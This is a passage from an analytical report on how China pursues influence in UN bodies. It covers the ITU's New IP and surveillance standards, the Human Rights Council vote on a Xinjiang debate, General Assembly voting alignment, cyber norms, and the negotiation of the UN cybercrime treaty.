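ETNO, which represents European telecom operators, accepted that some future services, such as augmented reality, would need more than current networks could easily offer. It still opposed the New IP proposal because operators might have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself, and because the ITU would duplicate the work of the IETF and other bodies. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also recommended against pursuing the work in its *Response to “New IP, Shaping Future Network” proposal* (2020). The IETF replied to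 the ITU on 30 March 2020, questioning several of the proposal's claims and warning of interoperability problems.

Some of these objectors had interests of their own. The IETF stood to lose control of its core protocol, and ETNO's members would have had to pay for new equipment. The sponsors still needed to answer the objection about compatibility, regardless of who raised it.

### The renaming and the refusal

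In July 2020 Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" (FVCN), meaning specialised networks for particular industries. The text of the proposed study questions did not change, according to *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T* (Badran, 2022), a presentation by an Internet Society official. Huawei and two Chinese operators disagreed that it was the same proposal. In November 2020 they submitted a paper to Study Group 13 on how the FVCN studies differed from the New IP studies, *About fundamental differences between the Future Vertical Communication Networks (FVCN) studies* (2020). The ITU restricts the paper to registered users, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

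In December 2020 Study Groups 11 and 13 declined to take up New IP as new work and agreed not to discuss it again until at least March 2022, when the assembly that sets ITU-T's programme would meet. The project had the backing of a Chinese ministry, Huawei and two of the country's largest operators, but it could not go ahead without agreement.

Ideas similar to New IP kept appearing. In March 2021 Study Group 13 received a proposal for "polymorphic networking", which would combine several addressing systems, and another for holographic communication. That September the study group for security received a proposal on the security of timed delivery. The 2022 assembly added a reference to "intrinsic security", one of New IP's slogans, to its cyber security resolution. Badran sees these as parts of New IP returning separately, and warns that opponents will need to stay alert.

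The evidence for a coordinated plan is limited. Badran's slides do not name the sponsor of each proposal, and researchers elsewhere were also working on holographic communication and timed delivery. But if the sponsors were trying again, the committee system helped them, because they could submit each piece to a different study group and opponents would have to attend every one.

### State control or industrial policy

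Some critics saw New IP as a tool of state control. Huawei's slides included a "People ID" among the possible addresses, and the operator of a network that can address individuals can more easily identify, favour or cut off particular users. Moving the design work to the ITU would have given governments the final say over rules that engineers now set. MIIT, which regulates China's telecom industry, was a sponsor of the proposal.

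But China already censors and monitors its internet using the existing protocols, and it can require new technology at home without the ITU's approval. Some of the security features also had ordinary uses, such as stopping attackers from forging the sender's address on a packet, which they often do. The IETF had published methods for preventing this, but many operators had not adopted them.

The evidence for an industrial motive is more direct. Sharp found that Huawei's tutorial described a design "clearly oriented toward Huawei's Big Packet Protocol" when it should have set out general requirements. A company whose technology becomes the standard gains a head start and can collect royalties on its patents. Huawei also sells the equipment that operators would have needed.

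China could have benefited even if no other country had adopted New IP. World Trade Organization rules are meant to stop governments from using domestic technical standards to favour local companies, and require members to use international standards where these exist. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China can take a domestic standard to ITU-T, win approval for it there, and then require foreign companies to follow it in China as an international standard.

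An ITU focus group began studying the networks of 2030 in 2018. Verizon of the United States, KDDI of Japan and Rostelecom of Russia joined Chinese companies in supporting an extension of its work. The IETF later judged that the group's reports were not clear enough to start writing standards from.

The industrial explanation is therefore better supported, while the case for state control depends mostly on what the design would have made possible. The two motives are compatible, since a ministry and an equipment maker can back the same proposal for different reasons. There is also an argument for not leaving internet standards to engineers alone. OXIL, a British research group, suggests that because Western, male engineers have written most standards, standards bodies have not always acknowledged the social and political effects of their work. Developing countries also have a formal voice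 in the ITU that they lack in a volunteer body such as the IETF.

### Facial recognition and surveillance

Chinese companies also proposed surveillance standards at the ITU. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that the telecom equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

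Specifications of this kind usually list the functions a system should have, such as capturing, storing and comparing images. National law, not the specification, decides whether the police may use the system. But a government can copy the list into a tender, and a company that helped write the list is likely to have a product that fits it.

The September 2019 advisory meeting endorsed a new topic on "visual surveillance systems and services" in Study Group 16. The official report covers it in one line of a list of routine changes and records no objection, but devotes pages to the arguments over the quantum and AI groups. Three months earlier, Study Group 13 had sent to Last Call a specification for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic, though the ITU's list does not include the drafters' names. The organisations whose work New IP threatened could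 send experts to oppose it, but people who appear on surveillance cameras have no comparable representation in a study group.

It is less clear how much these standards affect what governments buy. The Financial Times reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for cases in which Chinese companies had used standards to tie countries to their products under the Belt and Road Initiative, and found little beyond a few railway projects. They could not tell whether such cases were rare or poorly publicised. A government can also buy Chinese cameras because they are cheap or come with a loan, regardless of what the ITU has approved.

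### What the counts of Chinese activity measure

Researchers have counted China's contributions, committee memberships and posts. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022) breaks down ITU contributions by study group and looks for patterns in the work items. Huawei alone has reportedly introduced about 2,000 proposals to ITU study groups, on subjects including 5G, cyber security and AI. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, argued that China's influence in standards bodies had grown over two decades from negligible to rivalling that of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It attributed the growth to subsidies and a deliberate effort to place Chinese nationals in influential positions.

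China's participation grew more modestly at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets standards for products of all kinds. China took part in 465 ISO technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, behind only the United Kingdom and Germany. It ran the secretariats of 69 committees in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth.

The number of proposals is a poor measure of influence because the Chinese government pays companies for each one they submit. Sheehan and Feldgoise report a large volume of weak proposals, many of which the committees quickly reject. A better measure would be the share of proposals that are approved and then used in products, which requires tracking each one to market.

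To find out whether China manipulated the process, Sheehan and Feldgoise examined 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, made to a US government inquiry in 2021. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, two more said that the concern existed, and the other 12 reported no such problem. American standards professionals gave similar accounts in private conversations. Sheehan and Feldgoise concluded that manipulation "appears to be rare and largely unsuccessful", but called this tentative, because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.

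News coverage made the finding sound more alarming. TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to “manipulate” the ITU* reported that most Chinese efforts had failed but that a few were "serious, determined and dangerous", a phrase that does not appear in the Carnegie article. Sheehan and Feldgoise do mention a serious case, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, in which Chinese participants at two telecom standards meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this "a blatant violation" of the standards bodies' norms and rules.

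Some analysts consider ITU-T more vulnerable than most standards bodies because its members are governments and its procedures are weaker. Some American companies have left because of the volume of poor proposals, and many companies ignore its standards. The standards are voluntary, which limits the damage a bad one can do. But when companies leave, fewer engineers remain to challenge weak proposals, so governments that rely on ITU standards are less protected.

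### AI standards at the 2026 conference

When France opposed the AI focus group in 2019, it pointed out that the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, had failed to agree on AI the year before. The conference adopted a resolution on AI at its next session, in 2022. At its session in Doha in November 2026, the 179 member states attending decided by consensus to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international AI standards and help developing countries build the skills to use the technology, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026).

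These decisions set the ITU's programme of work but impose no safety requirements on AI developers. They do not specify which AI systems the standards should cover.

China did not block consensus. In its public account, the ITU credits the delegations collectively for the outcome and does not identify which states proposed or weakened particular passages. China's contribution to the AI text is not on the public record, so the episode is evidence that China accepted a general commitment to AI standards, but not that it led or weakened one.

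Seizo Onoe of Japan won another term as head of the office that supports ITU-T's work, Business News This Week reported. Chinese companies have other ways to take part. ZTE sits alongside Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch in July 2026. The commission has no regulatory powers (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In the study groups, Huawei and other Chinese companies can propose AI standards through the same process they used for New IP, and other members can object at the same stages.

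## Winning votes at the Human Rights Council

At the ITU, a few objectors could stall a Chinese proposal because approval depended on consensus. The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, which discusses abuses and makes recommendations to governments, votes when its members disagree, and a simple majority decides. To win there, China needs other governments to vote with it or at least abstain.

### How a majority comes together

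The General Assembly elects the Council's 47 members for three-year terms. Africa and Asia-Pacific have 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, Western Europe and others 7, and Eastern Europe 6. African and Asia-Pacific states therefore hold 26 seats, two more than the 24 needed for a majority when every member votes.

The General Assembly elects the Council's members, but the regional groups often settle the outcome before the vote. In October 2026, 15 candidates stood for 15 seats (Xinhua, *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council*, 2026). *A United Nations with Chinese characteristics?* (Okano-Heijmans and van der Putten, 2018) found that China had stood at every opportunity, won every time, and been off the Council for only one year (2013) since it began work in 2006. No state may serve more than two consecutive terms, and China has now reached that limit again,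 so it will have no seat in 2027.

A state without a seat cannot vote, but it can still propose drafts and co-sponsor other states' drafts. Undecided governments can see from a long list of co-sponsors that they would not be alone in supporting a draft. Governments also test their support with joint statements, which one ambassador reads out on behalf of many states. Signing one commits a government to very little, but puts its name on a public list.

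Ambassadors vote on instructions from home, so lobbying takes place in capitals as well as in Geneva. A government under pressure from both sides can abstain. Because the Council counts only votes for and against, abstaining can help the side the government would otherwise have voted against. A draft needs 24 votes to pass if all 47 members take a side, but 19 if 11 of them abstain.

### The vote on a Xinjiang debate

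On 31 August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. China had little influence inside the office, where four of the 503 regular professional staff were Chinese nationals at the end of 2013, according to Okano-Heijmans and van der Putten. China had much more influence in the Human Rights Council, which had to decide what to do with the report.

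The United States submitted a draft decision on 26 September. The draft had two paragraphs, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council's failure to protect Uyghurs in China*. It took note of the report and called for a debate in March 2023, without condemning China or setting up an inquiry. Ten states presented the draft, according to CSW (2022), a Christian charity that campaigns for religious freedom. Only four of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Lithuania) had a vote.

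The Council rejected the draft on 6 October by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It was only the second time in the Council's 16 years that a motion had failed, Swissinfo's *UN body rejects debate on China's human rights record* noted. Human Rights Voices' *U.N. Human Rights Council draft decision* names the states in favour, and FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022) names those against. Sorting the names by regional group gives this breakdown:

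| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 11 |

Somalia was the only African state to vote for the debate. Honduras, Paraguay and the Marshall Islands also voted for it, but they had less to lose because they then had diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than Beijing. Several Muslim-majority states, including Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal, voted against it. Indonesia did too, although it voiced concern about Xinjiang, according to CIVICUS Lens' *China*. Ukraine abstained and later asked the Council to record its vote as in favour, which would not have changed the outcome.

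The margin was narrow. The draft would have passed if two of its opponents had changed sides, or if three of them had abstained.

Before the vote, China's ambassador, Chen Xu, rejected the proposal and accused Western governments of ignoring their own human rights problems. DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) credited the result to Chinese lobbying. A Western diplomat told the Associated Press that it was always hard to vote against a permanent member of the Security Council, and that economic ties made the choice "genuinely difficult" for some. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cited observers who said many developing countries feared losing Chinese investment (*West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote To Debate China's Treatment*, 2022). These are outsiders' explanations of other governments' votes, and supporters of a defeated motion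 have reason to blame pressure.

Votes on other countries give a rough check on these accounts. Yeni Şafak's *Iran rejects Canada-led rights resolution adopted by UN committee* reports that in November 2026 the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, adopted its yearly resolution on Iran by 76 votes to 27, with 64 abstentions. Cuba, Indonesia and Pakistan voted against it, as they had against the Xinjiang debate. Some of China's support therefore came from governments that also oppose the UN singling out other countries.

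That cannot account for the whole result. On Iran, most of the governments that did not vote in favour abstained, and only 16 per cent of those taking part voted against. On Xinjiang, 40 per cent voted against, although the draft asked for much less. Either fear of offending China or effective Chinese lobbying would produce this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two bodies have different members, the votes were four years apart, and an armed conflict involving Iran came between them.

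### Competing joint statements

Critics of China's conduct in Xinjiang moved to the General Assembly, where Canada read a statement to the Third Committee on behalf of 50 states on 31 October 2022. They were the largest group yet to publicly denounce China's abuses there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Record Number of States Condemn China's Persecution of Uyghurs* (2022). A year later Britain spoke for 51 states, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Condemn China's Crimes Against Humanity* (2023). Cuba and then Pakistan responded with statements defending China's policies in Xinjiang, which attracted more signatories than the critics' statements.

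China also reads out its own joint statements, usually on broader themes. The table lists some of these beside statements by China's critics.

| Date | Who spoke | States | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, twice | China | 140 | Support for a "community of shared destiny" |
| October 2022 | Canada | 50 | Persecution of Uyghurs |
| October 2023 | Britain | 51 | Crimes against humanity in Xinjiang |
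| October 2025 | China | 28 | Opposition to unilateral sanctions |
| November 2025 | A group including the US, Britain and Japan | 15 | China's human rights record as a whole |
| September 2026 | China | 71 | How the UN should handle human rights |
| October 2026 | China | 28 | Opposition to unilateral sanctions and coercive tariffs |

The fall from 51 signatories to 15 may overstate the decline in criticism of China, because the statements covered different ground. The 2025 text, reproduced in *Joint Statement on the Human Rights Situation in China* (Japan's mission to the UN, 2025), also dealt with Tibetans, Christians, the Falun Gong spiritual movement and mass surveillance. A government willing to sign a statement on Xinjiang might not have accepted all of it. Canada, which had spoken for the 50 signatories in 2022, did not sign. Support for other human rights statements fell too. At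 the same session, a statement against reprisals on people who cooperate with the UN had 70 signatories, down from 80, according to ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights activists.

The number of signatories is also a poor guide to how a vote would go. The 2026 resolution on Iran had 46 co-sponsors, fewer than the 50 or 51 states that signed the Xinjiang statements, but it passed comfortably because 30 other states voted for it and most of the rest abstained. It is unknown whether a Xinjiang resolution would gain votes in the same way. Critics have continued to raise Xinjiang, and in October 2026 China publicly rebuked six governments, including Ireland and Lithuania, for their comments in the Third Committee.

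China's statements on sanctions use the language of human rights to criticize Western governments. Speaking for 28 states in October 2026, its ambassador in New York, Fu Cong, said that unilateral coercive measures violate the rights to life, health, development and education (Xinhua, *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN*, 2026). The signatories included Russia and Iran, which had their own reasons to agree because both are under heavy Western sanctions.

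### China's own resolutions

For its first decade on the Council, China mostly tried to avoid criticism. In June 2017 it proposed its first resolution, on "the contribution of development to the enjoyment of all human rights". The resolution had 48 co-sponsors, all developing countries except Russia. The Council adopted it by 30 votes to 13, with 3 abstentions.

The Vienna Declaration, which UN members adopted by consensus in 1993, had already said that development helps people to enjoy their rights, but added that a lack of development "may not be invoked to justify" restricting internationally recognised rights. The dispute in 2017 was about this second point. The United States objected that China's text suggested that countries pursuing development goals could "deviate from their human rights obligations and commitments". The European Union also complained that the text put development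 ahead of human rights.

In 2018 the Council adopted a second Chinese resolution, on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights, with only the United States voting against. Chinese diplomats had long used the phrase for trade and investment between states. Critics objected to applying it to human rights because human rights law gives individuals claims against their own governments, while this cooperation takes place between governments. A government that refuses to discuss a prisoner's case can say it prefers dialogue to confrontation.

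Neither resolution changed any state's legal obligations under human rights treaties. Okano-Heijmans and van der Putten were more concerned about the long term. They expected that, if China's approach prevailed, state sovereignty and the right to economic development would replace civil and political rights as core values of the international system.

China's later statements develop the same ideas. On 30 September 2026 its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the Council on behalf of 71 states that it is up to each country's people to assess and improve their own human rights situation. The statement, as reported by the Iranian news agency ABNA in *China, en nombre de 71 países, exige mejorar gobernanza global de DDHH*, also called for an end to "selectivity", by which China means criticism of particular countries. It endorsed the work of UN human rights experts, provided that they carry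 out their mandates objectively and impartially. Under these principles, outside experts would still have a role, but a government could dismiss an unwelcome finding as politicised.

China does not oppose most human rights resolutions. Okano-Heijmans and van der Putten report that it has voted for them in the General Assembly more often than the other permanent members of the Security Council have. Most Human Rights Council resolutions pass by consensus, so votes such as those on Xinjiang and development cover only the minority of resolutions that are disputed.

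### Why states vote with China

Researchers have more data on votes in the General Assembly. *China's influence at the United Nations* (Garcia-Herrero, Storella and Weil, 2024), a study for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses a database of about 5,200 roll-call votes since 1971. When China voted yes, a country scored 1 for also voting yes, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for voting no or being absent. The study averages a country's scores over a year to measure its alignment with China, and measures its alignment with the United States the same way.

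From 2000 to 2022, most regions' average voting alignment with China lay between 0.6 and 0.8. If China votes yes on ten resolutions in a year, a country that votes yes on six, abstains on two, votes no on one and misses one scores 0.7, because each abstention counts as half. Regional alignment with the United States mostly ranged from just under 0.2 to about 0.5. China and the United States voted differently on 84.7 per cent of all the resolutions.

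Income was the main factor in how countries' votes aligned. The poorest countries voted with China most often, but even high-income countries had alignment scores of at least 0.6 with China and under 0.5 with the United States. G77 members usually scored about 0.1 higher with China than other countries did.

Alignment with China changed little as China grew richer. China's share of world exports more than doubled, and from 2007 it launched a series of global initiatives, but regional scores stayed roughly level and were slightly below their 2013 peak. Garcia-Herrero and colleagues conclude that trade has not drawn countries towards China's positions. Countries within a region could still have moved in opposite directions without changing its average. The EU's score fell from a maximum of 0.7 in the decade before 2013 to between 0.55 and 0.61 afterwards, and its members trade heavily with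 China.

The scoring method counts a missed vote the same as a vote against China, which may lower the scores of small countries with few diplomats. It also leaves out resolutions adopted by consensus, so the data exaggerate disagreement among states. The study does not cover the Human Rights Council or investigate why countries vote as they do. Poor countries differ from rich ones in income, political systems, colonial history and dependence on loans, and a comparison of income groups cannot separate these causes.

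Other research summarised in the study suggests that political and economic ties have some influence on votes. Dreher and colleagues found in 2008 that democracies voted more like the G7, the group of large rich democracies, than authoritarian governments did. They also argued that countries avoid voting against trade partners for fear of losing access to those partners' markets. Amighini and García-Herrero (2023) found that a country's trade with Russia explained its votes on the war in Ukraine better than its trade with China did. Members of the Belt and Road Initiative were more likely to take a neutral position on those votes, but they may already have been closer to China before they joined.

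China's usual majority shrank in votes on Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, every region except South Asia had an average alignment with China of 0.56 or less, and most of the world voted closer to the United States than it normally does. Shared opposition to interference did not help China, because Ukraine's sovereignty was at stake.

### Coalition politics, agenda-setting or dilution

Much of this is ordinary coalition politics. Developing countries already voted much as China did before it became a major lender, and the Lowy Institute's finding that China moved towards them after 2015 suggests that China's own shift explains some of the agreement. Western states also vote as a bloc, and all seven members of their regional group supported the Xinjiang debate.

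China went further in the Xinjiang vote, where it and its supporters kept a subject off the Council's agenda after a report by the UN's own human rights office had raised it. They won a Council decision, rather than causing deadlock or diluting a text. Agenda control can matter more than the wording of a resolution, because a body cannot make recommendations about a case it refuses to discuss. The high share of votes against, compared with the Iran resolution, is the best sign that China's power added votes to the usual coalition, although it does not show whether governments were responding to threats, promises or their own caution.

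China's resolutions on development and cooperation come closer to dilution, but China drafted new language to compete with the old and won a majority for it, rather than weakening someone else's text in exchange for agreement. Thirteen states voted against the 2017 resolution but could not stop it. If the Council required consensus, any one of them could have blocked it or demanded changes, but China could also have prevented the Xinjiang debate without winning over any other member.

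## Negotiating texts on cyber security and cybercrime

China could outvote its critics at the Human Rights Council. UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace run on consensus, so China and its opponents have had to bargain over wording there. Separate talks on a cybercrime treaty could fall back on a two-thirds vote. The records of the treaty talks name the governments behind many of the proposed changes, which makes any weakening of the text easier to trace.

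### What the experts accepted in 2015 and refused in 2017

Cyber security has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 1999, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. For years the Assembly left the detail to small groups of government-nominated experts, who reported only by consensus. Groups that included Chinese experts agreed in 2013 and 2015 that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. The 2015 report also listed some legal principles and eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

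The next group, of 25 experts, tried to spell out which parts of international law apply, and failed in June 2017. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists three proposed additions to the 2015 principles: the right to respond to another state's unlawful acts, the right of self-defence, and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

Accounts differ on who objected. *Back to Square One?*, published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, names Russia, China and Cuba, while Just Security names Cuba and says Russia and China "reportedly" objected too. Cuba, Russia and the United States published their experts' explanations, according to the European Society of International Law paper *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, but accounts of China's position are second-hand. The Cipher Brief, an American security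 news site, reported that Russia and China feared the United States would use the new wording to justify retaliation for hacking.

A commentary in Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the controversy "manufactured". It pointed out that the UN Charter, which the experts had already accepted, includes the right of self-defence, and that no country seemed to deny that this right covers a cyber operation amounting to an armed attack. But a sentence about self-defence is easier to cite to justify a particular counter-attack than a general reference to the Charter, so the objectors had a practical reason to oppose including it.

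The American expert, Michele Markoff, had wanted clear and direct statements on these points, and said the draft report fell short of the group's mandate. Both camps therefore preferred no report to one on the other's terms. *The Year in Review*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes two accounts of the collapse. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the text until Cuba refused at the last moment. In the other, the views of China, Russia and the United States on cyber conflict were too far apart for any wording to reconcile.

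Two consensus reports followed in 2021, one from a new expert group that included China and one from a working group open to all UN members. The experts returned to humanitarian law, noting that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict. This gave supporters a mention of the subject, with a limit for the objectors on how anyone could use it.

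### The 2025 report and the permanent mechanism

A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. It agreed on three yearly reports, though China and ten other states recorded reservations on the 2023 report. Gafoor circulated successive drafts of the final report and presented the last as a "finely balanced package", warning that attempts to reopen it could wreck the agreement. The group adopted it on 11 July 2025.

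The group dropped or reduced several parts of the text during drafting. It did not adopt a checklist, planned as an annex, of practical steps for carrying out the voluntary norms. Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that several states had doubted whether one list could suit every region and culture. The final report kept the idea that new norms might emerge but left it out of the recommendations. Digital Watch also reported from the meeting that the Arab Group complained about the loss of the text's dedicated sections on international law.

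More than one side lost something in these changes. Russia has long pushed for a treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace, and China has usually let Russia take the lead, so the weak language on new norms was probably a concession by both. The loss of the checklist and the legal sections mattered more to Western governments. China's part in these changes is hard to isolate, partly because Nicaragua spoke at the final session for a group that included China, Russia and Iran.

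In return, every government got a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, in place of a series of temporary groups. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) counts the forum and a worldwide directory of government contacts among the working group's main achievements. *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), by the British digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, argued that the concessions made to reach consensus raised serious concerns. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, by the British defence institute RUSI, also judged the report heavily watered down.

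### Whether the norms changed China's conduct

The norms are voluntary, and no UN body checks whether states follow them, so evidence about compliance comes mainly from the governments and security companies that investigate intrusions. In February 2024 the United States and several allies accused Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, of hiding in the networks of American energy, water and transport operators. China denied the accusation.

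If the accusation is right, China accepted a norm protecting critical infrastructure in 2015 and later prepared to attack such infrastructure. China could still argue that it had not broken the norm, because the norm covers intentional damage and the allies reported access and preparation.

It is even harder to tell whether the norms had any effect. We would have to estimate what China would have done without them, and the number of known intrusions depends partly on how hard investigators look. The accusers are also rivals of the accused and have secret evidence that outsiders cannot check. RUSI describes persistent state-linked operations as a general pattern, so the norms have not stopped such operations. They may have made some targets less attractive to China, but public attributions cannot show whether they did.

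### A Russian initiative for a cybercrime treaty

The main existing treaty on cybercrime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, had about 70 parties, and Western governments wanted more states to join it rather than write a new one. Russia proposed negotiating a UN treaty, and in December 2019 the General Assembly backed the proposal by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions.

Zhang and Creemers (2024), in *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty*, argue that China's main aim was to get a UN treaty, more than any particular provision in it. Many Chinese scholars praised the drafting of the Budapest Convention but objected that only a few Western states had negotiated it. They feared that its spread would weaken the UN's central place in world affairs.

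In May 2021 the negotiating committee voted 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions, to adopt Brazil's proposal for a two-thirds majority rule. The United States had wanted consensus, which would have limited the treaty to terms every state could accept, and Russia had wanted a simple majority. Western states voted for Brazil's proposal, while China and Russia voted against it. China, presumably expecting to be in the majority, opposed a rule that made it harder to override a minority. Critics who think China seeks deadlock would have expected it to support such a rule.

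Zhang and Creemers compared the wording of governments' submissions on which acts to criminalise, and placed each on a scale between those of Russia and the European Union. The great majority, including those of Brazil, India and South Africa, were closer to the EU's. The method measures similarity of language, so it can miss differences in intent. It also gives China no score of its own, because Russia submitted its early papers on behalf of China and several other states.

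China later departed from Russia's list. Russia, North Korea, Egypt and other states wanted offences based on what people publish or say online, including extremism, incitement to subversive activities and genocide denial. China did not co-sponsor the amendments proposing these offences in the 2023 drafts.

In negotiations on cybercrime, China concentrated on crimes that its own police face, such as money-laundering. Fraud made up about 32 per cent of Chinese cybercrime convictions between 2016 and 2018, and online gambling about 10 per cent. China also supported an offence of using technology to organise, plan or commit violent acts that seriously threaten public safety. Zhang and Creemers considered the offence's wording ambiguous and open to abuse.

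### China's proposals and the final text

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) contains the final text. The table compares that text with the positions Zhang and Creemers record for China.

| Subject | China's position by 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Probably a condition of its agreement | Article 5 protects sovereignty and bars states from exercising jurisdiction on each other's territory |
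| Violent acts threatening public safety | A new offence | No such offence |
| Computer-related theft | Include it | A single article covers theft and fraud |
| Limits on police powers | A general reference to human rights obligations, without naming privacy or specific rights | A general reference that does not name privacy, plus a requirement of proportionality |
| Sharing evidence with other states | Cover the treaty's own offences and other serious crimes | Covers serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
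| Refusing to help another state | Remove the section on grounds for refusal | A state may refuse if it believes the request aims to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions, among other grounds |

China kept the sovereignty article, but the article's wording closely follows the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime, so the treaty does not give China a new doctrine of sovereignty over cyberspace. The article matters in practice because the Budapest Convention lets police obtain data stored abroad with the consent of whoever controls it, without asking the other government. Chinese scholars regarded this as a breach of sovereignty and a possible cover for espionage. The search powers in the UN treaty, by contrast, cover only systems and data on a state's own territory.

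The article on safeguards is the clearest case of dilution, and several governments contributed to it. Singapore, Malaysia, Pakistan, Egypt, Russia and Iran were among those that wanted to delete it in January 2023, while China wanted to keep a more general version. The United States, whose data protection rules differ from Europe's, proposed removing a reference to protecting personal data, and the EU objected. Later that year governments were still debating whether to include the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, and the final article includes only proportionality. The final article is close to China's proposal, but other states had pushed for weaker safeguards.

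Majorities also weakened China's own proposals. The treaty creates offences in eleven articles, most of which concern attacks on computers, fraud and sexual abuse. It omits most of the wider list of offences that China and Russia wanted.

### The votes of August 2024

On 8 August 2024 the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, asked the committee to approve the treaty by consensus. Iran objected to several provisions, and the chair announced that the committee had exhausted its efforts to agree. Iran then requested votes on seven deletions and lost all seven.

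| Proposed deletion | For | Against | Abstained | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reading the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights (Article 6) | 23 | 102 | 26 | Abstained | For |
| The words "without right" in the offence on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 | For | For |
| Option to limit that offence to real people or visual material | 51 | 94 | 10 | For | For |
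| The words "without right" in the offence on sharing intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 | Abstained | For |
| Option to extend the definition of intimate images to some people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 | Abstained | For |
| The whole article on safeguards (Article 24) | 11 | 110 | 30 | Not listed | For |
| Right to refuse help with discriminatory requests (Article 40) | 25 | 109 | 17 | For | For |

Russia voted for every proposed deletion, and China voted for three. Two of those three would have widened the ban on child abuse material by removing exceptions. The third would have weakened protection for people whom governments pursue abroad, and China's vote for it is the strongest evidence in the record of China trying to remove a safeguard at the end of the negotiations. India also voted for that deletion, and it voted to delete the human rights clause in Article 6, on which China abstained.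 Neither deletion came close to passing, so China gave up little by abstaining.

The committee then approved the treaty without a vote, and China did not block it. If the rules had required strict consensus, Iran alone could have blocked the treaty.

### Whether the treaty is too weak on rights

Critics say the treaty's safeguards are too weak for the police powers it requires. States must let their police collect electronic evidence of any crime, even one otherwise unrelated to computers. Each state sets the safeguards in its own law, and independent review is required only "as appropriate". In a country that punishes dissent, police could use these powers to find dissidents. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, warn of consequences for privacy, free expression and fair trials. They also note that governments have yet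 to agree on how far non-governmental organisations may take part in the treaty's meetings.

Supporters reply that poorer countries need a way to obtain evidence held abroad, and training to use it. António Guterres said at the signing ceremony that the treaty was a vow to leave no country "defenceless against cybercrime", according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. Japan and Singapore, whose positions on which acts to criminalise were not close to Russia's, argued during the talks that excessive safeguards would hamper cooperation. Supporters can also point to the human rights clause and the right to refuse discriminatory requests, which large majorities voted to keep.

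These protections work best when a request reaches a government that is willing to refuse it. They do little when a government is collecting evidence against its own people, or when two repressive governments cooperate. Repressive governments could already do both without a UN treaty, but the treaty gives them a common procedure and a claim to technical assistance.

### Signatures and the next round of offences

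The General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. In October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi, and China signed on the first day. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 states had signed by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

The *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Qatar exempted itself from the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, so a state can also weaken its obligations after negotiations end.

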